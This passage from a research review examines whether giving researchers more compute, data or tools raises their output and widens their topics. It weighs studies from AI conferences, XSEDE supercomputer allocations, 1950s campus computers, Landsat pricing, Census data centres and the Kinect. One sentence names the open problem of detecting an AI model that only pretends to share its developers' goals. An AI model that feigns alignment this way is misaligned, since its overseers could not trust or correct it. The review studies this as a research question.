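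On the balance and Rao–Stirling measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying from 2017. The Weitzman measure also levelled off, but at a different time. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic model and equal numbers of papers from each year, and generally found the same rise and plateau, with a decline in some versions. On their main measures, the field was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, so "stall" is a fairer description than their interpretation of a tendency towards narrowing.

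Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by drawing 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all published after 2015. Papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Their follow-up is less convincing. They ran 18 versions of a model of the diversity of 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, allowing for how much each one published. Being a company was associated with lower diversity in 15 versions. But only seven of the 18 estimates are large enough, relative to their uncertainty, to be statistically significant even at the lenient 10 percent level, although the published table marks all 18 as significant.

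Universities also differ in how varied their AI research is. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest range of topics in the data, alongside Google and Microsoft, while smaller institutions in other countries tended to have a broader range. The margins of error are wide, and Klinger and colleagues advise caution. But these four universities are among those that work most with companies, and they were not the ones with the least compute. If the pattern is real, an access programme that gives most of its GPU-hours to the strongest applicants may do little to increase the variety of topics.

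For safety, which topics researchers study matters more than how many. Companies were over-represented in work on GPU software, recommendation systems and advertising, but also on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Work on adversarial examples is robustness research, so by this measure companies did relatively more of one kind of safety work than universities. Academics were over-represented in work on medical imaging, healthcare, pandemics, and the legal and ethical side of AI. A shift of research towards universities would probably have brought more work on the problems AI creates for society and a smaller share on adversarial attacks.

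Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, compared academic and company papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They measured how unusual each paper's combination of references was, a common proxy for novelty. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median paper from a company-only team, but company papers were more likely to be among the most cited. Both differences remained after they adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

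In these data, joint teams are the closest match to academics with access to company resources. Liang and colleagues found that joint papers were well cited but less novel than those academics wrote alone. Company resources may lead academics to choose conventional projects, or companies may prefer to work with academics whose projects are already conventional. The data do not include compute, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Influence also seems to run mostly from companies to academics, because company teams tend to cite other companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers with high computing needs cite academic work less than papers with low needs do.

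Klinger and colleagues caution that not all of this variety is necessarily a benefit, since some of the diversity in universities may come from habit or from a lack of the skills and hardware to use better methods. Ahmed and Wahed found signs of this in abstracts from AAAI, a large AI conference. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about older techniques and the cost of computation, while large companies wrote more about deep learning. If those university researchers were using older techniques because they had no GPUs, free compute would let them do the work they wanted to do but would also make the field less diverse.

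#### Later evidence on narrowing

Nobody seems to have repeated Klinger and colleagues' comparison of companies and universities on more recent papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) comes closest to replicating the overall trend. It sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics, then measured how unequal the topics were in size with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every topic is the same size and close to 1 if one topic has almost all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

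Zhou and colleagues consider this consistent with Klinger and colleagues' finding, and both studies suggest that deep learning eventually made research more concentrated, or at least stopped it from spreading out. But from 2012 to 2017, diversity rose in Klinger and colleagues' arXiv data and fell in Zhou and colleagues' conference and journal data, probably because the papers came from different sources. Few AI researchers posted on arXiv before 2012, so the early growth in its diversity may partly reflect new kinds of researchers starting to use the site. Conferences and journals give a steadier picture of the field, which is a reason to put more weight on Zhou and colleagues' result. Their study did not compare companies with universities or measure compute, and its data stop just before ChatGPT.

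Since then, AI research has shifted toward foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many applications are built. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that papers on these models rose from 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Research on foundation models can address very different questions, so this doesn't prove that the questions narrowed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from before and after 2022. It found no change in the diversity of physics and mathematics, but described computer science, of which AI is only a part, as converging around deep learning and generative AI.

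A shortage of compute is probably one reason for the convergence. It can lead thousands of researchers to use the same few ready-made models, as happened on a smaller scale with BERT. Extra compute could reduce that dependence if researchers used it to train their own models.

### How much hardware a paper uses

Word and author counts don't measure how much compute researchers used. Two teams tried to find out by searching the full text of papers for details of the GPUs used.

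The study of foundation models covers 34,828 papers accepted by the eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, of which 5,889 are foundation model papers. It also gives a larger total of 6,517, which includes another 751 papers that their authors had withdrawn or that ICLR, one of the eight conferences, had rejected, minus 123 of these that also appeared among the other conferences' papers.

The team used a language model to extract the GPU details and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very many. The typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could also use four GPUs for days at a time, so researchers may be fitting their projects to their hardware. Nearly half the papers were about inference (running a finished model), and only 13 percent were about pre-training. Pre-training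 papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers on security, the team's closest category to safety research, seemed to use fewer GPUs than other papers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Most papers do not mention their hardware. The software found the number of GPUs in about 17 percent of papers and the type in 24 percent, but it misses some mentions. In a check on the 312 surveyed papers, it found the number in 116, while human readers found it in 172. For 140 papers, the team had both the published number and the author's own answer. In 46 percent of these, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 percent, fewer. Some authors explained that the extra machines had run experiments left out of the paper. Published figures are therefore closer to the compute used for the final experiment than to the compute used for the whole project.

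The sampled papers that ICLR rejected used somewhat less hardware on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Once a paper was finished and submitted, hardware doesn't seem to have made much difference to whether it was accepted.

#### Does more hardware bring more influence?

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, covered only language processing, but in more depth. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the top speed of that type of GPU. The measure leaves out time, so eight GPUs of the same type score the same whether they ran for an hour or a month.

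The median capability of the hardware used in papers rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mainly because researchers moved to newer GPUs and to machines with three to eight of them. Only about 12 percent of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more. Hardware was most powerful in work on AI agents, code and language modelling, and least powerful in traditional subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis. Papers with company authors reported more powerful hardware than other papers, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for topic, year and conference.

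In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by hardware capability accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability, but received 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. They would have received about 20 percent of the citations if hardware and citations were unrelated. About 14.5 percent of them were among the most cited tenth of papers for their year and conference, compared with 9.1 percent of the others.

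Papers that use more hardware also differ in other ways, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for topic, year, conference, team size and number of institutions. In their model, papers with ten times the hardware capability ranked 3.52 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 5.8 points. When they ranked papers against a broader field, using percentiles from OpenAlex, the difference was 1.26 points and might have been due to chance.

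Adding GPU capability to a model that already included a paper's topic, year, conference and team raised its R-squared by 0.0042. R-squared is the share of the variation between papers that a model accounts for, so GPU capability accounted for another 0.42 percent of the variation in citation rank. A guess of the 50th percentile for every paper would typically be wrong by about 29 percentile points, and explaining 0.42 percent of the variation would reduce that error by about 0.06 points.

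Compute can affect citations even when R-squared is small, because citations also depend on timing, fame, luck and the quality of the idea, and almost any single cause looks small next to all of these. The 3.52 points are the better guide to what extra hardware might do for a group of papers on average, while R-squared is the better guide to how poorly GPUs predict which papers will be influential. Both suggest that a funder shouldn't expect hardware alone to raise citations much. Among papers with data on authors' past citations and their institutions' standing, adjusting for these factors lowered the estimate slightly, from 3.13 to 2.74 points.

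Citation rank is also a limited measure for evaluating access programmes because it only compares papers with one another. If a programme gave every research group ten times the compute, the average paper would still be at the 50th percentile, even if every paper had become more useful. Chen and colleagues' result is about whether better-equipped papers outrank others, so it doesn't test the argument that broader access helps the field as a whole learn more.

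### What is missing from the records

None of these studies looked at researchers whose access to compute was decided by something independent of them, so selection bias could explain part of every correlation. Causation also runs the other way, because well-cited groups find it easier to raise money for their next machine. The 2012 turning point was an external change, but it changed the value of compute, data and skill at the same time. Natural experiments in access to compute handle these problems better, though most come from fields other than AI.

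Chen and colleagues could calculate capability for only 38.5 percent of their papers, and those papers may not be typical, since researchers with a large cluster may be more willing to describe their hardware than those with one old GPU. After allowing for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that the type of institution did little to predict whether a paper gave its hardware, but this check can't rule out differences they had no data on. The figures also leave out hardware that belongs to somebody else. A researcher who sends a million questions to a company's model may use a great deal of compute without owning a GPU, and the paper would not show how much. Such work has grown since 2022, so the newest hardware figures are probably the least complete.

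These datasets also include only finished, public papers, so they miss projects abandoned for lack of compute. Groups with little compute can publish only the work that little compute allows, so comparing their papers with those of richer groups may well understate how much the lack of compute limited them. Companies can keep results private, and they hold more back even when they publish. In a sample of 94 papers that introduced new models at NeurIPS, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time and all-company teams about 49 percent. If companies do safety research that they never publish, the records will overstate how much of the field's safety work depends on universities.

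## Natural experiments with computing power

Economists have studied two natural experiments in access to compute, both in the United States: the rationing of supercomputer time between 2015 and 2022, and the arrival of universities' first computers in the 1950s and 1960s.

### How XSEDE rationed supercomputer time

The Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE) gave researchers at US institutions time on a network of supercomputers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $257 million on it between 2009 and 2022, when a successor called ACCESS took over. Astronomers used it to simulate galaxy formation, and drug researchers used it to screen candidate molecules. In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) used the way XSEDE divided up its machines to measure how extra compute affects research. The journal *Organization Science* has since asked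 for a revised version of the paper (Boudou, 2026).

XSEDE awarded time in three steps, four times a year.

1. Researchers applied for a number of service units, each roughly equal to one processor core running for one hour. They had to support the number with test runs.
2. A committee of about 60 scientists judged how much compute each project needed. When they wrote their reviews, they didn't know how much XSEDE had to give or how much everyone else had requested.
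3. Demand exceeded supply, so staff moved some projects to similar machines with spare capacity, then cut the recommended amounts with a formula until the total fitted.

The formula was

Award = (1 − G) × (R<sub>n</sub> + F × R<sub>o</sub>) × S

where R<sub>n</sub> is the part of the recommendation that NSF funding supported and R<sub>o</sub> is the rest. F gave NSF-funded work priority, and S made the cuts smaller for small projects. G was the general cut, which a computer program set so that the awards matched the supply.

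Suppose the committee recommends 10 million service units for a project that gets 60 percent of its funding from the NSF, with F at 0.75 and S at 1. In a busy quarter, G might be 0.2, and the project would receive 0.8 × (6 + 0.75 × 4) = 7.2 million. In a quieter quarter with G at 0.1, it would receive 8.1 million. The extra 0.9 million depends only on what other people asked for.

Boudou and McKeon therefore treated the size of the cut as close to random after accounting for the recommendation and the NSF's share of the funding. To check this, they looked for signs that better researchers got smaller cuts. The share of the recommendation that researchers received was unrelated to their seniority, their type of university, or how many papers and citations they had before joining. Researchers who seemed to have asked for more than they needed didn't receive a larger share either.

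### The effect on the number of papers

The study covers 711 grants between 2015 and 2022, counting each lead researcher's project and any renewals as one grant. On average, researchers requested 61.5 million service units, the committee recommended 41.7 million and XSEDE awarded 35.7 million. Boudou and McKeon report that the average grant received 90 percent of the recommended amount, although a tenth of grants received 59 percent or less. They identified the resulting papers by searching for acknowledgments of XSEDE and by using a database in which researchers reported their own papers.

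Their main regression is

ln(papers) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × (allocated ÷ recommended) + δ × ln(recommended) + γ × (NSF share of funding) + field and year terms + error

The regression controls for recommended compute because larger projects produce more papers regardless of how much compute they receive. It also includes field and year terms, so it compares grants only with others that started in the same field and year. This excluded 188 grants that had no others to compare with. The remaining 523 received 85 percent of their recommended compute on average.

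The estimate of β<sub>1</sub> is 0.902. Boudou and McKeon convert this into about 15 percent more papers for every additional ten percentage points of the recommended amount that a grant received. But the outcome is a logarithm, so ten points multiply the number of papers by e<sup>0.0902</sup>, or 1.094, a rise of about 9 percent. The 15 percent seems to come from dividing the rise for a full hundred points, 146 percent, by ten. The margin of error runs from 4 to 15 percent, so the published figure is at the top of the range.

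The average grant led to 6.4 papers. If XSEDE had given it 95 percent of its recommendation instead of 85 percent, it would have led to about 7.0 papers, or 7.4 by the published figure. For a grant with the average recommendation, the extra ten percentage points would be about 4.2 million service units, so by the lower estimate each additional paper would take roughly 7 million units. A few very prolific grants, one of them with 97 papers, pull up the average. A more typical grant produced about four papers and would have gained a little over a third of a paper from the same increase.

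Output also rose more slowly than compute. When Boudou and McKeon measured compute by amount instead of share, 10 percent more compute was associated with about 6 percent more papers.

### The effect on topics and citations

To see whether compute affected what people studied, Boudou and McKeon used Dimensions, a database of research papers that extracts key phrases, which it calls concepts, from each abstract. They measured four things about each paper:

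- popularity: how often other XSEDE researchers used the same concepts
- newness: the year in which the concepts first appeared in XSEDE papers
- unfamiliarity: the share of concepts that the researcher had not used in the few years before joining XSEDE
- breadth: the number of different concepts

For each grant, they averaged over its papers and also looked at the most extreme ones, such as the paper with the least popular topic. The table gives the change their coefficients imply for ten more percentage points of the recommendation.

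| Measure | Average paper in a grant | Most affected paper in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of topics | −6.5% | −16% (least popular) |
| Newness of topics | no clear effect | 0.4 years newer (newest) |
| Unfamiliarity to the researcher | no clear effect | +1.2 percentage points (least familiar) |
| Breadth | +4% | +7% (broadest) |
| Citations, relative to field and year | no clear effect | −6% (least cited) |

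Boudou and McKeon report some of these effects differently. For example, they write that ten points led to topics about four years newer, but the coefficient of 4.2 years is for a hundred points, so the effect of ten points is about five months. The coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level.

They conclude that researchers with more compute do more unconventional work, mainly in their most adventurous papers. But the figures for extreme papers have a flaw. One die averages 3.5, while the highest of six dice averages 5.6. Similarly, when a grant produces more papers, its most obscure, newest and broadest papers will tend to be more extreme, even if the researcher's taste in topics hasn't changed. More compute did produce more papers, so some of the effect in the right-hand column would have appeared without any change in taste.

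The averages don't have this problem, and they show that topics became less popular and papers broader. The popularity result is more convincing, because breadth depends on how Dimensions counts concepts, and it counts them loosely. In the paper's own example, an article about a method for solving one family of equations has 22 concepts, including "example problems", "popular algorithms" and five different phrases containing the word "parallel". A 4 percent increase is about one more phrase per paper.

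The evidence for a fall in citations is also weaker than it sounds. Only the least-cited paper in each grant had significantly fewer citations, which would tend to happen anyway when a grant produces more papers. Citations to the average paper fell by an estimated 2 percent or so, with a margin of error from a 6.5 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The standing of the journals didn't change. The study is also a chapter of a 2026 dissertation, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, which describes a trade-off between exploring new areas and having an impact. That trade-off may exist, since fewer people work on unpopular topics and could cite the papers, but the 2024 figures don't establish it.

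### Doubts about the XSEDE estimates

The main analysis included only grants that had led to at least one paper. Boudou and McKeon began with 1,063 grants and excluded 230 for which they found no papers, along with others that had data errors or that they could not match to a researcher. Some of the 230 may have produced papers that didn't mention XSEDE, but others probably produced nothing. If extra compute rescues projects that would otherwise fail, the main estimate misses that benefit. Boudou and McKeon tested whether grants that received a larger share of their recommended compute were more likely to appear in the sample and found no clear effect. The margin of error runs from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise in that likelihood for each additional ten percentage points of recommended compute.

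The study also counts only papers that came from XSEDE, not everything the researchers published. A chemist with a smaller cut might have run more of a project on XSEDE and less on the university's own cluster, which would raise the number of papers acknowledging XSEDE but not the total. Boudou and McKeon argue that there was little scope for this, because a large simulation often has to run on one machine and most university clusters are too small. Two researchers they interviewed said similar things about their own work. Even so, a scientist whose simulations had to wait could have spent the time on other papers.

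Renewals could also bias the estimate. Boudou and McKeon added up each grant's compute over its whole life but grouped grants by starting year. In 2021, several new machines joined XSEDE, and cuts almost disappeared. A project that ran from 2018 to 2022 would therefore have received a larger share of its recommendation than one that began in the same year and soon ended, and it would also have had longer to publish. Controlling for the total recommendation removes some of this effect, since long projects have larger totals, but perhaps not all of it. Boudou and McKeon worry instead that renewals make their estimate too low, because successful projects may have won larger recommendations, which the formula cut by more.

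The estimates come mostly from fields far from AI. Materials research, biophysics and materials engineering had the most grants, and computer science was not among the most common fields. Most of the computing ran on CPUs. Among XSEDE's ten busiest systems, the two listed as GPU systems supplied between 5 and 6 percent of the service units used.

Everyone in the sample also already had access. About 80 percent worked at the most research-intensive universities, and most applicants had to run tests on XSEDE's machines before requesting a full allocation. The study can therefore show the effect of giving an experienced user 95 percent of what a project needs instead of 85 percent. It can't be used to estimate the effect of giving first-time users access to a supercomputer, which is closer to what advocates of broader access have in mind.

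### The first computers on campus

The 1950s provide a better test of first access. Until then, scientists did long calculations with slide rules, punched-card machines and teams of people working for months. Electronic computers were about a thousand times faster, but so expensive that universities acquired them years apart. The UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in today's money.

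*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) uses surveys and archives from the period to trace 2,200 computers at 184 US universities. Some universities got computers later than others for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their science. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago waited until 1958, when a manufacturer donated the same model. Until the late 1960s, researchers could hardly use a computer off their own campus, so when they got access depended largely on when their university installed one.

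Comparing universities that had a computer with those still waiting for one is a difference-in-differences design. But a university that could get a computer might also have been hiring more scientists in every field. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also compared subfields, which makes the design a triple-difference. They measured each subfield's reliance on manual calculation before electronic computers existed by the share of its papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned terms such as "slide rule", "punched card" or "least squares". They then divided subfields into calculation-heavy and calculation-light.

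Suppose university A gets a computer in 1955 and university B gets one in 1965. In 1950, each publishes 20 calculation-heavy and 20 calculation-light papers. In 1960, A publishes 40 heavy and 30 light papers, and B publishes 28 heavy and 24 light. The gap between heavy and light has grown by 10 papers at A and 4 at B, so the estimated effect of the computer is 6 papers. A hiring boom at A that added the same number of heavy and light papers would not change this estimate.

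Ten years after a computer was installed, calculation-heavy subfields in the physical sciences were publishing about 15 percent more papers, relative to calculation-light ones, than they would have without it. Their papers received about 22 percent more citations each, relative to the light subfields. In the social sciences, the gains were about 10 percent in papers and 32 percent in citations per paper. Results for the life and health sciences were unclear, probably because the amount of manual calculation a subfield did in the 1940s was a poor predictor of whether it would later use computers.

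These figures are relative, so heavy subfields could have gained at the expense of light ones. To check, Aldighieri and Malpassi estimated the effect on each subfield separately. After the computer arrived, subfields near the top of the calculation scale published about 31 percent more papers, and those near the bottom about 17 percent more. Citations per paper rose by 51 and 24 percent, respectively. The light subfields don't seem to have lost anything. But they had little use for a computer, so some of their 17 percent may reflect universities that were growing anyway. The 14-point difference between the two groups is therefore a safer estimate of the computer's effect than either figure alone, and it is close to the 15 percent from the triple-difference.

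The design can't rule out that funding for particular subjects at particular universities contributed to the effects. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission helped bring the computer to New York University and had strong reason to support calculation-heavy physics there as well. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that universities often paid for computers out of special equipment funds and donations, and that the size of the effects closely follows a measure fixed before computers existed. These points make the funding explanation less likely, though Cold War money also went to quantitative subjects. The data are also incomplete, since only about 10 percent of papers from the period record where their authors worked.

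Aldighieri and Malpassi's evidence on breadth is their weakest. Topics per paper rose by 0.37 in the heavy subfields and 0.17 in the light ones, but they entered a zero for any year in which a university published nothing in a subfield. A university's first paper on crystallography therefore raised its average from zero, even if the paper was very narrow. The measure can rise because papers became broader or because universities entered new subfields.

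#### From observation to simulation

Computers also affected the kinds of research scientists did. Aldighieri and Malpassi used a large language model to sort 177,243 papers by method and trained a smaller model to sort the rest. Across the period, about 48 percent of the work was empirical, 18 percent was theory, 11 percent developed methods and 1 percent was simulation. The remainder was mostly reviews and reference material. After a computer arrived, the empirical share fell and the shares of methods and simulation rose, while the rise in theory was less certain. The number of empirical papers still rose, but more slowly than other work.

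Theory often grew in subjects such as plasma physics, where researchers had written down the equations long before they could solve them. Similarly, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but no computer could make this practical until about 1950. Papers that used computers also cited more old, neglected work than other papers. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that many fields had plenty of ideas but too few tools, which would explain why output and citations rose together within a few years.

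That would also explain why the citation results differ from XSEDE's. A university's first computer let researchers work on valuable problems that had been out of reach for decades. By 2015, supercomputer users had presumably already done the most obviously valuable work, and used an extra tenth of an allocation for their next priorities.

### Universities with and without supercomputers

Other economists have compared whole universities, a weaker method because universities choose whether to buy a supercomputer. In *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014) asked whether departments produce more with the same resources when their campus has a powerful machine. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), they divided 212 institutions into those with a machine on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers,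 and those without. The inputs were the number of faculty and the entrance test scores of new graduate students, and the outputs were publications and PhDs.

Apon and colleagues found that chemistry departments with a TOP500 machine were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35 percent more efficient. Physics departments gained less. The study found no gain in economics, English or computer science, and mixed results in biology.

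The lack of a gain in English is reassuring, because nobody would expect one. But the published abstract lists history among the subjects that gained, whereas HPCwire lists evolutionary biology. Few historians need a supercomputer, so a gain in history suggests that universities with supercomputers were better in ways that the inputs didn't measure. If so, the estimated gains in chemistry and civil engineering may also be too high.

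Of the results in these studies, the one for computer science comes closest to AI, but it has limits as evidence. Apon and colleagues published it in 2014, when deep learning had only just taken off. Computer science also covers much more than AI, and many of its researchers design algorithms or software that they can test on an ordinary machine. The result does show that a computer science department can have a very powerful computer on campus without publishing more.

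An earlier study by Apon's team found that universities that invested in a TOP500 machine then won more NSF funding and published more articles than their own historical average, according to the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*. Where they didn't keep investing, funding and articles fell after only two years. This is also a correlation, and universities that stop buying computers may be in financial trouble, but the decline fits how quickly hardware ages. An access programme that pays for one cluster and never replaces it may have a short effect.

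*Powering Innovation* (Wang, Huynh and Tang, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare universities with and without high-performance computing platforms. Universities with a platform became significantly more efficient at producing research. The effect varied by region, ranking and type of university, and it varied non-linearly with how much good research and how many elite researchers a university already had.

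Wang and colleagues found that platforms worked partly by attracting top researchers. This benefits the university with the platform, but if a leading chemist moves there from another university, the country may end up with no more research than before. Comparing the two universities then counts the move twice, as a gain for one and a loss for the other. The XSEDE study avoids most of this problem because researchers with smaller cuts usually stayed in the same job.

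### What carries over to AI

In the study of early computers, the gains were largest in fields where calculation was already a struggle. If the same holds in AI, most of the benefit of spreading GPU-hours evenly will come from the minority of projects that need a lot of them, such as pre-training experiments. That would fit CSET's survey, in which heavy users worried most about running out of compute.

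How much extra compute would help safety research depends largely on whether the field has a backlog of questions that researchers know how to answer but can't afford to, as weather forecasting did in 1922. Cost is the main obstacle to answering some questions, such as how dangerous abilities develop during pre-training. In other areas, researchers are still working out what to measure. For example, nobody has a settled way to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. More GPU-hours won't by themselves produce one, though they would let researchers try more candidate methods.

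AI researchers also have more ways around a shortage of compute than XSEDE's users did. A materials scientist whose simulation won't fit on the university's cluster may have to abandon it, while a language researcher with four GPUs can download an open-weight model, use a smaller one or pay a company to run a large one. For many AI researchers, extra compute could therefore increase the number of papers by less than XSEDE's 9 percent.

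XSEDE's shift towards less popular topics may not carry over to AI. Popular topics in materials science don't necessarily need the most compute, but AI's most popular topic, large models, does. Extra GPUs could therefore narrow the range of AI research instead. Evidence from the 1950s also suggests that research moves towards whatever computers do well. In AI, that could mean more large experiments and a smaller share of work on theory, law or ethics, even if the amount of such work doesn't fall.

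The scale is also different. XSEDE's grants were between about 30 and 100 percent of what reviewers recommended, so they provide little evidence about the effect of giving an academic ten or a hundred times as much compute. The first computers increased computing power by that much, but they also replaced the people who did calculations by hand, so they resemble credits for AI agents as much as they resemble time on a cluster.

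AI projects are shorter than either study allows for. In the survey for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, half of projects took 123 days or less. Any gain could appear within months instead of the ten years over which Aldighieri and Malpassi followed universities. But a programme that takes a year to approve an application could provide compute too late to help answer the research question.

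Natural experiments on compute within AI are rare. The 2012 breakthrough that Ahmed and Wahed studied made GPUs more valuable without giving any university more of them. The United States introduced controls on chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls reduced supply, but *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* found that AI benchmark scores improved after successive rounds of controls. Scores were rising everywhere at the time, so the improvement doesn't show that the controls helped or that the chips didn't matter.

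None of these studies measured whether research made anything safer. A programme that recorded the awards its reviewers recommended before cutting them could repeat Boudou and McKeon's analysis for AI and count safety papers separately. The XSEDE estimate is evidence that compute can raise output among researchers who already know how to use it, but it doesn't show what share of the extra AI work would be safety research.

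## Natural experiments with data, tools and funding

Access programmes often provide datasets along with compute, and economists have better evidence on datasets than on GPUs. Unlike the XSEDE study, most studies of data, tools and networks follow people who got something for the first time or at a much lower price. But unlike a GPU-hour, which only one project can use, a dataset can be copied without leaving less for other researchers.

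### Cheaper satellite images

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972, and researchers use the images to track changes such as deforestation and urban growth. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let researchers share images for free. A study comparing three places at two dates needed six images, so its data cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

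Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, measured the effect using gaps in the Landsat archive. Because of clouds and technical faults, Landsat had many clear images of some places by 1985 and few of others, and cheaper images help only research on places that have images. The researchers divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared well-covered blocks with poorly covered ones before and after 1995, using about 24,000 papers that mentioned Landsat.

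The number of papers per year on well-covered blocks tripled relative to poorly covered blocks, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both started very low, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about half, so the number of papers per studied block roughly doubled. Much of the growth therefore came from researchers doing more work on each place, not from their studying more places.

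Research on well-covered blocks might have grown faster for other reasons, but the result held when Nagaraj and colleagues excluded China, where science was expanding quickly. Landsat papers also grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences. Some of that growth could still come from researchers switching to Landsat from other data. A forester who used Landsat images instead of aerial photographs after 1995 would add a paper to the Landsat count without increasing the total number of scientific papers.

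#### New users and new questions

After 1995, Landsat papers increased most at universities outside the world's top 50 and in countries that were not rich. Nagaraj and colleagues also compared papers by "incumbents", which had at least one author who had used Landsat during the expensive years, with papers by "newcomers", which had none. Newcomers' papers covered 3,982 places that no Landsat paper had studied before, compared with 1,965 for incumbents' papers. Newcomers wrote more papers, and each was also 15 percent more likely to cover a new place.

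The newcomers tended to study places near home. Outside the United States, the newly studied places were on average 3,196 kilometres from the authors who studied them. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that the average would have been 5,799 kilometres if incumbents had done the work. Newcomers also brought new subjects. A Chinese researcher, for example, used Landsat to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a topic that Western users might never have chosen. Newcomers' abstracts contained 2.49 words per paper that were new to Landsat research, compared with 1.73 for incumbents. (Nagaraj and colleagues call this a 38 percent difference, but the two figures imply 44 percent.)

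This evidence on diversity is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers. It compares the years before and after 1995 without a control group, and Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates for new study locations descriptive rather than causal. Chinese researchers were publishing more on most subjects in the 1990s, regardless of the price of images. Newcomers also weren't necessarily poor, since a new doctoral student at a rich American university would count as one. The study is good evidence that cheaper data led to more papers, and some evidence that it brought in different people with different questions.

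### Census records in secure rooms

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual people and firms. Economists can analyse them only in secure rooms called research data centres, after the Bureau has approved the project and checked the researcher. The network grew to 31 centres between 1994 and 2019. The timing of each opening depended partly on chance and geography. Some centres opened years after a university won the grant, and Stanford waited until 2010 because Berkeley already had a centre nearby.

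In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) followed 10,060 US economists who work mainly with data, comparing those whose university got a centre with similar economists elsewhere. After a centre opened, economists there wrote about 0.006 more papers a year using the confidential records, more than doubling the average of 0.005. They also published 0.023 more papers a year in leading journals, an 18 percent rise on the average of 0.126. Government reports and other policy documents also cited their work more often.

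Most of this gain can't have come from using the records directly. Even if every extra paper based on them had appeared in a leading journal, those papers would account for only about a quarter of the increase. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the records, the estimated effect on publications fell by only 21 to 25 percent. They conclude that the centres also helped economists who never visited, by exposing them to new questions and methods. The gain appeared only among economists who cited research based on the records or had colleagues who used them.

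Several checks count against the possibility that the universities that got centres were strengthening applied economics anyway. Output was not already rising before the centres opened, theoretical economists at the same universities gained nothing, and departments didn't grow. Economists at other universities in the same city also gained. The comparison between economists who cited research based on the records and those who didn't is less persuasive, because people cite that research when their own work is already moving towards it.

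Economists at universities with a centre became 9.3 percent more likely to work on subjects associated with the records, such as labour markets, trade and the productivity of firms, with no clear change in other subjects. They were also somewhat more likely to take up subjects new to them, but this result just missed statistical significance.

Distance affected poorer researchers most. Use of the records fell by more than half at 50 miles from a centre, and beyond five miles most users had outside funding, which could pay for a research assistant to work in the secure room. Researchers whose university didn't belong to the group running a centre usually also paid $15,000 to $20,000 a year. All researchers could apply on the same terms, but how easily they could use an approval depended on where they worked and how much money they had.

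### A games camera in computer science

The case closest to AI is the Kinect, a $150 camera Microsoft launched in November 2010 that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Within a week, a student had written free software that let other machines read its data. Motion-sensing researchers had previously needed 3D cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000, and had to write complicated software to work out depth and movement from the images. The Kinect did much of this automatically.

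Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, studied what computer scientists and electrical engineers published between 2007 and 2014. Insiders were researchers who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and outsiders were those who first did so afterwards. The study matched both groups with other researchers who had similar numbers of papers and co-authors and a similar range of topics before the launch, then compared how their output changed.

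| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% |
| Papers per year, leaving out those on motion sensing | not reported | +36% |
| Number of different topics per year | +5% | +43% |

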